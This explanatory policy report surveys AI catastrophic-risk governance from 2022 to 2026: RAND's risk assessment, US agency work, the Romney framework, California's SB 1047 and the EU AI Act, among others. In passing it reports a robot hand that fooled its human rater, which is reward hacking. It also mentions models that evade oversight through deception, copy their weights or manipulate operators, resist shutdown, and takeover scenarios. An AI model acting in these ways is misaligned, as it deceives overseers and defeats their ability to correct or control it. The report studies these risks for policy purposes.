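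Allen also predicted that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw large training runs unless some shock changed its mind. By the end of 2024, the United States had no new AI agency, no licensing of large models and no limit on training. The administration also opposed restricting access to model weights. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* quotes the administration's main report on the subject, by the Commerce Department's NTIA, which advised that "the government should not restrict the wide availability of model weights". NTIA recommended that the government do its own research and build expertise instead. Chip export controls and mandatory reporting resembled parts of Gladstone's plan, but both had begun before Gladstone's report came out.

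The government came closer to licensing two years later, under a different president. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted the release of some Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to delay another. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called this a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme" in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. A bill from that July would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to deal with imminent catastrophic risks, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. Gladstone AI may have had some influence through its briefings. In the company's own press release, Steve Bunnell, a former adviser at Homeland Security, credits it with preparing the department's leaders for generative AI, but his testimonial cannot show that the company's ideas became policy.

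### The 2022 Act and RAND's assessment

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law on 23 December 2022, five months before the extinction statement. It defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Toby Ord's definition is broader and includes futures that people survive. The Act defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. The U.S. Code lists nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and "emerging technologies" among its examples of threats, but does not mention AI by name.

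The Act required the secretary of homeland security to report to Congress within a year, and every ten years after that. Each report must contain experts' estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, a forecast of whether it will rise or fall over the next ten, and a list of possible threats, even very unlikely ones. For the most worrying threats, the secretary must estimate likelihood and consequences separately "where reasonably feasible and credible". The law requires officials to study extinction but places no duty on AI developers.

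Homeland Security asked for help from RAND, a research organisation that runs a policy centre for the department. RAND announced the results in a newsletter of 31 October, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), about ten months after the first report to Congress was due. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) examined six hazards, including AI. Like the Gladstone report, it stated that its findings did not necessarily reflect the department's opinion. The table shows its judgements on AI and three of the other hazards.

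| Hazard | Most serious consequences | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Makes other catastrophes worse; could destabilise societies and disempower humanity | Deeply uncertain; depends partly on human decisions | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Nuclear war | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths and billions of indirect ones; possible extinction | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
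| Pandemics | Widespread illness and death; economic and social disruption | Human behaviour is raising it | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for accidents and engineered germs |
| Asteroids and comets | Worldwide destruction; possible extinction | About once in 10 million years for an object 3 km across | Geological records and astronomical observations |

This summary of the findings lists human extinction as a possible result of nuclear war and of a large impact from space, but not of AI. It describes AI as a different kind of hazard because AI has no physical force of its own and instead makes other dangers worse, "like pouring gas on a fire". For example, an AI system might wrongly report incoming enemy missiles, and a president who believed the report might order a nuclear strike. AI could also help someone design a germ capable of causing a pandemic, though making it would remain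 difficult. According to the summary, such failures do not require superintelligence, and existing systems could already add to the chaos. But it reports inadequate evidence that the added chaos would lead to a global catastrophe within 30 years.

Willis and colleagues also explained how AI systems come to pursue the wrong goal. They described a 2017 experiment in which Paul Christiano and others trained a robot hand to grasp a ball, with a human observer rewarding it for success. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding it, which fooled the observer into rewarding it. A system like this can fail without anyone noticing, and Willis and colleagues added that an AI system that behaved adversarially might be hard to shut down.

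They were nevertheless dismissive of the idea that AI could take over, writing that its likelihood over a century is "unknowable" and that they saw no convincing evidence it could happen within 30 years. They also found it unclear how losing control of a very capable system would lead to catastrophe, and called such scenarios "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles". However, the 30-year claim has thin support. Its footnote cites one work on AI consciousness and another on whether language models acquire abilities suddenly. Neither subject settles whether a system could disempower people, which it might do without being conscious and after improving gradually.

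The assessment gave no numerical estimate of the risk from AI, although the Act called for estimates where they were credible. It described the risk as "deeply uncertain", a technical term for cases in which analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main causes interact, what probabilities to assign or how to value the possible outcomes. A 30% chance of rain is an example of ordinary uncertainty because the forecast can be tested against weather records, but no comparable records exist for AI catastrophes.

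Some researchers have tried to fill the gap with surveys. In a 2022 survey of 559 machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI's long-run effect on humanity would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The figure was also 5% in a 2016 survey and 2% in a similar one from 2019. Willis and colleagues treated these numbers as a guide to what researchers believe rather than as measurements of the danger.

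Despite their difference in tone, Harris and colleagues at Gladstone and Willis and colleagues at RAND both admitted that they had little direct evidence about loss of control. Harris and colleagues argued that because the harm could be severe and irreversible, policy should "offer a wide margin of safety". Willis and colleagues instead wanted the government to fund research to reduce the uncertainty, and to develop detailed plans for a risk once there was adequate evidence for it. They listed a pause in AI development "until safety protocols are established" as one way to reduce the risk, but did not recommend it. For response and recovery, they suggested food stocks for nuclear war and new medicines for pandemics but nothing for AI, because they considered the possible paths to disaster too poorly defined for anyone to plan a recovery. That is consistent with their view of the evidence,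 but being unable to plan a recovery also strengthens the case for prevention.

### What the agencies did

Much of the agencies' work came from the 2023 executive order. In early 2024 the Commerce Department began using the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training and safety tests. In September it proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Companies reported in confidence, so outsiders cannot tell how much officials learned. Loss of control was within the scope of these reports because the order's definition of a relevant model included models that could evade human oversight through deception.

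The US AI Safety Institute, which the administration had announced at the Bletchley summit, opened within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency known for measurement rather than enforcement. In April the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, named Christiano, of the robot hand experiment, as its head of AI safety. He had spent much of his career working on how to keep advanced AI under human control. The institute's first draft guidance, published in July, nonetheless dealt with misuse, advising developers on how to stop people from using their models to make weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

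On 29 August the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The companies signed voluntarily, and the institute had no power to block a release. It published its first results with its British counterpart, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and on OpenAI's o1 in December. The testers measured how well each model could help with biology and cyberattacks, both of which concern misuse. They also measured its skill at software and AI development. That skill is relevant to loss of control, because recursive self-improvement would require AI systems that can do AI research, but it is also useful to customers. A high score would not show that a model was likely to resist its operators.

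In April the Department of Homeland Security delivered a report, required by the executive order, on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Its officials warned that AI could make such attacks easier, and that gaps in the existing rules on biological and chemical security added to the risk. They covered careless research as well as deliberate attacks, but treated AI only as an aid to people with dangerous materials and did not examine whether a system could escape human control. Six months later RAND gave the department another study, which considered an AI takeover but set the idea aside.

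Biden's National Security Memorandum of 24 October came closer to addressing loss of control. It made the AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers on safety testing, and required it to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models within 180 days. The tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and whether a model could act maliciously on its own or automate the development of other dangerous models. The Department of Energy would lead on nuclear risks, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret. The memorandum did not present any of this as a response to possible human extinction. Much of it aimed to speed up the adoption of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies and keep the United States ahead of its rivals.

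An accompanying framework barred agencies from using AI to remove people from critical steps in the president's decisions about nuclear weapons. The ban addressed the best-known fear about AI and nuclear war, that a machine would launch the missiles. Willis and colleagues had considered this the least likely way for disaster to happen. They worried more that a person would make the final decision based on a false warning from an AI system, and keeping a human in the decision does not by itself prevent that.

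## Congress and California in 2024

Biden's executive order required AI developers to report to the government, but a president could revoke it, so a more lasting requirement needed legislation. In 2024 a group of US senators proposed federal licences for the most powerful models, and California's Legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to guard against mass casualties, but neither became law.

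### The Romney framework

On 16 April 2024, Republican Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King wrote to the four colleagues who led the Senate's work on AI. They asked Congress to consider "a permanent framework to mitigate extreme risks" and attached their proposal (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024). The risks were that AI would help people develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. The senators granted that a determined person could already find much of the necessary information online, but they worried about a single tool that gathered it and explained it to non-experts.

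The framework would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, if they were general-purpose or meant for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work. The senators intended it to cover only future models. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing hardware would have to vet their customers and report large purchases. Developers would have to notify a federal overseer before training, build in safeguards against the four threats and protect the model from theft.

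Before release, they would also need a licence. A low-risk model might qualify for open release, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers. The Gladstone report, which had come out five weeks earlier, also proposed licences, but the senators did not copy its ban on the largest training runs. They left open who would issue the licences and offered Congress four options:

- a committee of several agencies, modelled on the one that screens foreign investment
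- the Commerce Department
- the Energy Department, which oversees the national laboratories and has long experience with classified information
- a new agency

The senators' framework left out the risk of humans losing control of AI. In the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Romney spoke of "enormous risks to national security and our humanity at large", but the dangers he described came from foreign adversaries and "bad actors". The senators also cited Biden's order as a precedent for their concern about weapons and cyberattacks, but they didn't mention its other example, a model that evades human control through deception. The overseer they proposed would have reported to Congress on unforeseen risks, so lawmakers could have added loss of control later.

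The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, objected to the omission a month later. In its comments to Romney's office, MIRI (2024) called the framework "an excellent first step" but asked for tests of "model autonomy". These tests would check for harmful behaviour that no user had requested, such as a model copying its own weights to a less secure computer or manipulating its operators. OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily committed to test for such behaviour.

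MIRI also wanted the tests to begin during training. A check before release can catch much misuse, because most criminals cannot use a model until its developer gives them access, but a model that acts on its own could do harm while still inside the company.

The fixed threshold was another weakness. MIRI cited an estimate that better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability about every eight months. If that trend held, a capability that took 10^26 operations in April 2024 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later, far below the threshold.

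### The December bill

On 19 December, the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, introduced a bill based on the framework. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, with $50 million to carry out the Act.

The office would design a test for developers to run before releasing a covered model. The test would measure how much the model increased a person's ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat. Developers would send in their results, and the office could then open a review lasting up to 90 days. If officials decided that a model's safeguards were inadequate, they could forbid its release. The developer could ask for another review or appeal to the commerce secretary. Anyone who knowingly released a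 forbidden model would face up to ten years in prison, and companies that broke the Act's other rules could be fined up to $1 million a day.

The bill was milder than the framework in that developers would no longer need a licence for every model. It was also narrower, because it barred the office from requiring tests for anything except the listed threats, whereas the framework had merely omitted loss of control. The baseline assumed a human attacker. The review applied only when a company planned to give outsiders access to a model, so a system that misbehaved inside the company would not have triggered it. Officials might still have counted a model that launched cyberattacks by itself as a cyber risk.

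The bill does not use the word "existential", and its findings concern terrorists, hostile states and national security. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, nevertheless praised it in a statement as the first comprehensive legislation on "the existential risks posed by AI". The bill lapsed when that Congress ended 15 days later, and Romney retired at the same time.

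### What congressional leaders recommended

The April letter went to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. The four senators published their own plan on 15 May. Miller and Hendrix (2024) recount in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* that the senators had held a classified briefing and nine forums that drew on more than 150 experts. One forum was titled "Risk, Alignment and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, took part in the forums and submitted a written warning of existential risk.

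The recommendations in the Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reflected little of that alarm. The report urged the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence. On the most extreme risks, the four senators asked committees for more analysis. The committees were to define artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, and then assess how likely it was and how dangerous it would be.

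The IAPP, an association for privacy specialists, found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" in the document. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, feared that leaving policy to the committees would delay legislation until it was too late. It wanted licences for the most advanced systems.

The House of Representatives had its own bipartisan task force, led by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat. In its December report, the task force favoured small legislative steps over one comprehensive law and wanted existing agencies to regulate AI in the industries they oversee. It found limited evidence for restricting open models. Neither chamber's report proposed new legal duties for developers to prevent AI from causing human extinction.

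On 31 July 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024, a bill to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in statute (LegiScan, 2024). Congress never passed it.

### How SB 1047 would have worked

California came closer than Congress to a binding law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. Its three sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sister organisation of the group that published the extinction statement.

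In the Legislature, the risk of extinction was part of the case for the bill. In a June analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) quoted AI company employees who warned of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". The committee called the bill a strong framework for oversight of that danger. It also noted that California had endorsed the Asilomar Principles, guidelines written by AI researchers and others in 2017, in 2018. One principle is that AI's risks may be catastrophic or existential. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) mentions weapons, cyberattacks and crimes, but does not use the words "extinction" or "existential".

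Until 2027 the bill would cover a new model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It would also cover a fine-tuned version of such a model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computation thresholds, but it could adjust the dollar amounts only for inflation.

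Suppose there are two invented companies, Alder and Birch, which both pay $0.75 million for every 10^24 operations.

| Project | Operations | Cost | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder trains a new model | 2 × 10^26 | $150 million | Yes |
| Birch trains a new model | 8 × 10^25 | $60 million | No, it is below both thresholds |
| Birch trains a larger model | 1.2 × 10^26 | $90 million | No, it costs too little |
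| Birch fine-tunes Alder's model | 4 × 10^25 | $30 million | Yes, and Birch becomes its developer |

According to the Assembly committee, the most advanced models in June 2024 had used roughly a tenth of the computation needed for the bill to cover them. Grok-3 passed that level in early 2025, so the bill might have started to cover models within a year.

**Which harms.** Developers would have to guard against "critical harm". The bill listed three kinds, and added other grave harms of comparable severity:

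- chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage
- conduct by a model, with limited human oversight, that causes the same level of harm and would be a serious enough crime if a person did it

The last item covered loss of control without requiring a court to decide whether a machine can have criminal intent. It would apply if the same act by a human would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The bill did not define "mass casualties", and it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

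Before training its model, Alder would have to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and every copy or modified version that Alder controlled. Alder would also have to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have to identify certain customers and be able to shut down those customers' work.

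Alder would also write a safety and security protocol and publish it with sensitive passages removed. The protocol would set out how Alder tested for critical harm, including harm from modified versions of the model, and when Alder would order a shutdown. It would also have to address the possibility that the model could be used to create another covered model in a dangerous way, which is close to the worry about recursive self-improvement.

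A developer covered by California's SB 1047 would have had to test its model before using or releasing it, and record the results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it internally, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance. SB 1047 therefore covered dangers from internal use, which the federal bill's release review would have missed.

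From 2026, Alder would hire an independent auditor every year and publish an edited version of the audit. A senior executive would sign an annual statement of compliance. The company would have 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general. These included the escape of a model's weights and a model acting without a user's request, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

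Alder would not be allowed to stop employees or contractors from telling state officials that it had broken the law, or to punish them for doing so. The same protection would apply if they had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if Alder had broken no law. Alder would also need an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

The attorney general could sue for damages or ask a court to order Alder to change its conduct. Developers who broke the safety rules could be fined only if the violation caused harm or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. Alder's first fine could reach 10% of its computing cost ($15 million), and later fines could reach 30% ($45 million). A court could compare Alder's protocol with those of its competitors when judging whether Alder had taken reasonable care.

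### The dispute over SB 1047

Supporters argued that the bill would turn developers' voluntary promises into legal duties. The Assembly committee noted that the required risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers already said they followed. Senator Scott Wiener later said in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill, and Hinton wanted "legislation with real teeth".

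The California Chamber of Commerce, the trade association TechNet and other industry groups opposed the bill. The Chamber's most concrete complaint was about an early version that exempted safe models. A developer had to decide whether a model qualified before training it, but could not find out what the model could do until afterward. The Chamber called this "a perpetual catch-22". The committee agreed that the rule was confusing and removed the exemption, which made the bill more consistent but put every covered model under the full rules.

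Open models caused a harder dispute. The Chamber feared that developers would have to build a shutdown mechanism into models that other people downloaded, and would be liable for whatever those people did with them. It wanted the person who intended the harm to be liable. In June legislators limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control, and the committee assured users that the open models they downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch".

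But part of the liability problem remained, because developers still had to consider how other people might modify their models. The committee doubted whether a developer could guarantee a model's safety after somebody else had fine-tuned it. OpenAI had found that a model's behaviour could begin to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or very roughly 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). GPT-4's original training had used 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many, according to leaked figures that may be unreliable. MIRI had likewise advised Romney's office to treat any model with published weights as if it had no safety training. On that view, a company might have struggled to publish a truly dangerous model under SB 1047, which supporters would consider a success and firms that relied on open models would consider a loss.

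Small firms were unlikely to face the bill's duties directly, because few could spend $100 million on one training run. The stronger objection was that start-ups and universities depend on open models that richer companies release. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* that the bill would hurt open development and academic research. OpenAI told Wiener that the federal government should handle frontier models because they affect national security. Congress was not close to passing a law, which weakened OpenAI's argument.

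Sceptics also questioned the evidence. Thorstad describes SB 1047 as "aimed largely at addressing hypothesized existential risks" and cites it as an example of policy interest exceeding what the arguments support. This criticism applies much more to the clause on models that act with little human oversight than to those on weapons and cyberattacks. The committee thought GPT-4 could possibly cause a critical harm but probably would not. It argued for regulating early, and quoted a think tank's warning that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harm.

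Legislators amended the bill ten times. Between June and August they replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care", a standard familiar from negligence law. They dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division, leaving a nine-member board to approve the state's regulations and guidance. They also removed the power to seek a model's deletion as a remedy.

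Opposition grew despite these changes. The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The Assembly approved it by 48 to 16 on 28 August, with 15 members not voting. The next day the Senate accepted the Assembly's version by 30 to 9.

### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill would regulate AI.

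Newsom objected that the bill selected models by cost and computation. Smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", he wrote, so a law aimed at the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". This concern was reasonable, since Biden's order had set a much lower threshold for models trained on biological data. But it was a reason to add smaller models to the bill, and the veto left the large ones uncovered as well.

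He also complained that the bill ignored how people would use a system, applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model whether or not it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Regulating AI according to its use works for a danger such as unfair hiring, which depends on where an employer uses the software. It works less well for weapons, because a model that can help design a virus has that ability even if its developer sells it as a writing assistant. Mowshowitz, who had supported the bill, argued that once a company had built an unsafe system, the state would have no way to enforce limits on its use.

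Newsom wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology and that were based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. The bill partly met the first demand by letting a state agency update the computation thresholds every year. Newsom did not specify what evidence would meet the second. Economic interest probably mattered too. Near the start of his message he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he later warned against curtailing innovation.

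Newsom did not reject the risk of catastrophe when he explained his veto. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting to protect the public. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and with those who thought California had no role in addressing national security risks. He added that a California-only approach might "well be warranted" if Congress failed to act. But he did not mention extinction or losing control of AI, and his references to "demonstrable risks" and "actual threats" suggest that he gave more weight to harms that experts could already document.

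Wiener replied that the governor had criticised the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He said he would have welcomed the advice while legislators could still change the text. Supporters would have needed 54 Assembly votes to override the veto, six more than they had won in August, and the Legislature let it stand.

### What became law

Newsom had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the 30 days before the veto. He said they regulated "specific, known risks". One required developers to publish summaries of their training data, and others dealt with deepfakes. On the day of the veto, he recruited AI experts to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Their work helped lead to SB 53, the narrower law that California passed in 2025.

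By the end of 2024, neither Congress nor California had passed a law requiring developers to test frontier models for catastrophic risks before releasing them. Licences, federal reviews before release, shutdown requirements and independent audits all remained proposals. Wiener complained after the veto that companies building extremely powerful AI faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", although Biden's order required some of them to report on their work.

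## Laws and plans in Europe and Asia in 2024

The European Union's AI Act entered into force two months before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It gave the makers of the most capable models legal duties like those that Congress and California had considered but not enacted. Other governments mostly wrote plans, founded testing institutes or promised laws. None of these governments created a legal duty that mentioned human extinction, but officials in Brussels, London and Beijing all published texts that raised the possibility of losing control of AI.

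| Text | Closest it comes to a danger to humanity | Level of recognition | Duty on AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force August) | "Issues of control", self-replicating models, harm to "the society as a whole" | Binding duty with penalties; the wording on control is in the preamble | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure |
| UK consultation response (February) | Systems that might "actively reduce human control" | Government policy paper | None |
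| UK King's Speech (July) | Not specified | Promise to legislate | None |
| Chinese party resolution (July) | Not specified | Party instruction to the state | None directly |
| Chinese AI Safety Governance Framework (September) | AI "attempting to seize control from humans" | Official guidance | None |
| South Korean AI Basic Act (passed December) | Safety risks from systems trained with very large amounts of computation | Binding duty with small fines | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, from January 2026 |
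| Japanese testing guidance (September) | Harmful output and misuse | Official guidance | None |
| Canadian AI and Data Act | Serious harm to individuals | Bill that never passed | None |
| Australian guardrails paper (September) | Hard-to-foresee risks from general-purpose models | Consultation | None |

Documents that used alarming language about AI were rarely legally binding. Chinese experts described a machine takeover in a document that companies do not have to follow. The EU's law imposes legal duties, but the most severe harm its preamble describes is an event that harms a whole city, field of activity or community.

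### How the EU came to regulate models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 to regulate how people use AI. It would ban a few uses, regulate "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and require transparency for some others. The Commission expected no more than 5% to 15% of applications to count as high-risk, according to Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024). Companies that supplied a model to other firms would only have to cooperate with them. That made sense for a model that sorts images, because most of the danger depends on where people use it.

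General-purpose models do not fit this scheme, since the same model can write letters, screen applicants and explain virology. In December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, the member states agreed to cover such models only in high-risk uses. A developer could have avoided the rules by forbidding those uses in its terms. The European Parliament went further in June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement. It wanted developers to identify and reduce risks to health, safety, basic rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment. Parliament also made human oversight a general principle, but its list of risks did not include AI escaping human control.

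The two sides then had to agree on one text, and the talks nearly failed. At a meeting of national officials on 9 November 2023, a week after the Bletchley summit, some governments opposed any rules for foundation models (another name for general-purpose models). Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early (Taylor Wessing, *AI Act at risk*, 2023).

France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper that the danger lies in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself, Digital Watch reported in *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. They proposed codes of conduct for the models instead of legal requirements, and Euractiv (2023) reported that the codes would at first carry no sanctions. Meyer (2023) wrote in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that under this plan the Act would have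 covered the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model behind it.

Meyer suspected that the governments were protecting their own companies. Germany championed Aleph Alpha, an AI developer backed by SAP and Bosch. Cédric O, a co-founder of the French developer Mistral, handled its lobbying and had been President Macron's digital economy minister until the previous year.

Motives aside, the objection was weak because a dangerous ability stays with a model however it is used, and the firms that build products on the model may be unable to fix the problem. Newsom's veto message had the same weakness ten months later. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, replied more practically that even minimal self-regulation would have to cover transparency and cybersecurity, which was what Parliament was asking for.

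Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. They kept codes of practice, but as a way for developers to show they were meeting binding duties. They also added a category, systemic risk, on top of the rules about uses. Kutterer thinks three things probably shaped this outcome: the shortage of time, the fierce debate about existential risk, and the EU's Digital Services Act, which already made the largest online platforms assess systemic risks. This is some evidence that the extinction warnings affected the law, but Kutterer was making an informed guess a month after the deal.

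### What the systemic-risk rules require

The Act defines a systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the models.

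A model belongs in the category if it is at least as capable as the most advanced models. Nobody had a settled way to measure this, so under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a model is presumed to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, for instance because it has very many users.

Suppose that Alder, the invented company from the discussion of SB 1047, plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations for a model it will sell in Europe. The Californian bill would have ignored a run of that size. Under the EU Act, Alder must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will pass the threshold. Companies book their computing well in advance, so Alder will usually know before training ends. It can argue that its model has unusual features and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission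 disagrees, Alder has four duties under *Article 55*, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (red-teaming)
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from developing, selling or using the model
- document serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattacks

Alder doesn't need permission to release the model, but the Commission can later demand that it restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine it. Alder would still have these duties if it published the weights, and might still have them if it kept the model in-house. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that the Act exempts some purely internal uses, but not models with systemic risk. The duties began to apply in August 2025.

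Negotiators had considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26. A prominent research paper of July 2023 had suggested 10^26 as a simple way to catch dangerous models, and Biden's order used the same figure. The EU chose 10^25, ten times lower, which Epoch AI estimated GPT-4 had already passed. Lawmakers wrote in Recital 111 that the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve, but it was still 10^25 in the version of the Act current in July 2026.

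### The passage on human control

The Act mentions loss of control in Recital 110, a paragraph of its preamble that imposes no duties itself. Lawmakers wrote there that international approaches had identified a need to pay attention to intentional misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase they copied almost exactly from the Bletchley Declaration. They also listed weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, and models that copy themselves or train other models, which comes close to recursive self-improvement.

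Within months, lawmakers had thus put wording from the non-binding Bletchley declaration into a statute, but they left out its strongest word, "catastrophic". The broadest harm they list is a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". The list is open-ended, so it does not exclude worse harms.

The recital matters in practice because the Commission's questions and answers on the Act give control problems with autonomous models as an example of systemic risk. A developer that left loss of control out of its risk assessment would therefore struggle to show that it had complied. The EU's later code of practice made this explicit.

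Kutterer found the definitions of high-impact capabilities and systemic risk circular. A model has high-impact capabilities if it is as capable as the leading models, and a risk is systemic only if it is specific to those capabilities. Most of the dangers that OpenAI listed for GPT-4, such as false or biased answers, had already appeared in smaller models, so a strict reader could exclude them. Self-replication would qualify more easily, but nobody had yet observed it. Read literally, the definition of systemic risk covers speculative dangers more easily than familiar ones, which is probably not what most of its drafters wanted.

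Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects that the EU AI Act lets companies decide what the risk is. In Carey's view, this makes legislators look as if they have acted, though they have not settled which systemic risks exist. Carey also sees a gap in how the Act covers models and the products made from them. A harmless model might become dangerous once another firm gives it tools and connects it to other software, but that firm may face little oversight unless its product is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

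The first complaint is serious, because a developer profits from finding its model safe. Still, lawmakers in 2023 could hardly have written the right tests for models that did not exist yet. The vague wording also helped politically, because governments that considered loss of control a fantasy could vote for "systemic risk" without changing their minds, much as they had accepted "catastrophic" at Bletchley.

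### Britain waits, then promises a law

On 6 February 2024, the UK government under Rishi Sunak published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to a consultation on its light-touch policy of March 2023. Ministers still wanted existing regulators to handle AI within their own fields, but they admitted that this worked badly for the most capable general-purpose models. Such models did not fit within any one regulator's remit, and existing law often fell on the firms using a model rather than on the developer that could fix it. The French, German and Italian governments had wanted to regulate in this way three months earlier.

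The response has a short passage on "autonomy risks", in which the government wrote that some experts believe future AI agents could reduce human control and increase their own influence. The government noted that people disagree about how likely this is, and did not describe how bad the result might be. In a list of questions for later, officials asked when it might be necessary to pause a model's development, and whether developers should have to consider risks to "society or humanity at large".

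They also accepted that every country would eventually need legislation. They suggested applying it to a handful of developers, chosen by training computation and by tests of dangerous capabilities. Before legislating, however, the government wanted to satisfy itself on several points:

- existing measures were no longer adequate, and existing legal powers could not fill the gap
- companies could not be relied on to keep their voluntary promises
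- new rules would significantly reduce the risk without unduly holding back innovation and competition

These conditions would be hard to meet before something had gone wrong. The same document warned that companies were competing intensely and that their commercial interests might not match the public's. If so, companies are most likely to break voluntary promises when they are under the greatest pressure to release a model, and a government that waits for proof that they have done so will act late.

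Much therefore depended on the AI Safety Institute. Officials called it an "early warning system" and stressed that it was "not a regulator". It would test leading models before and after release, with access the companies had volunteered, and had begun testing by February. It would not certify any model as safe, because the available methods might not justify doing so. If its testers found a dangerous capability, they would talk to the developer about safeguards and work with the rest of government.

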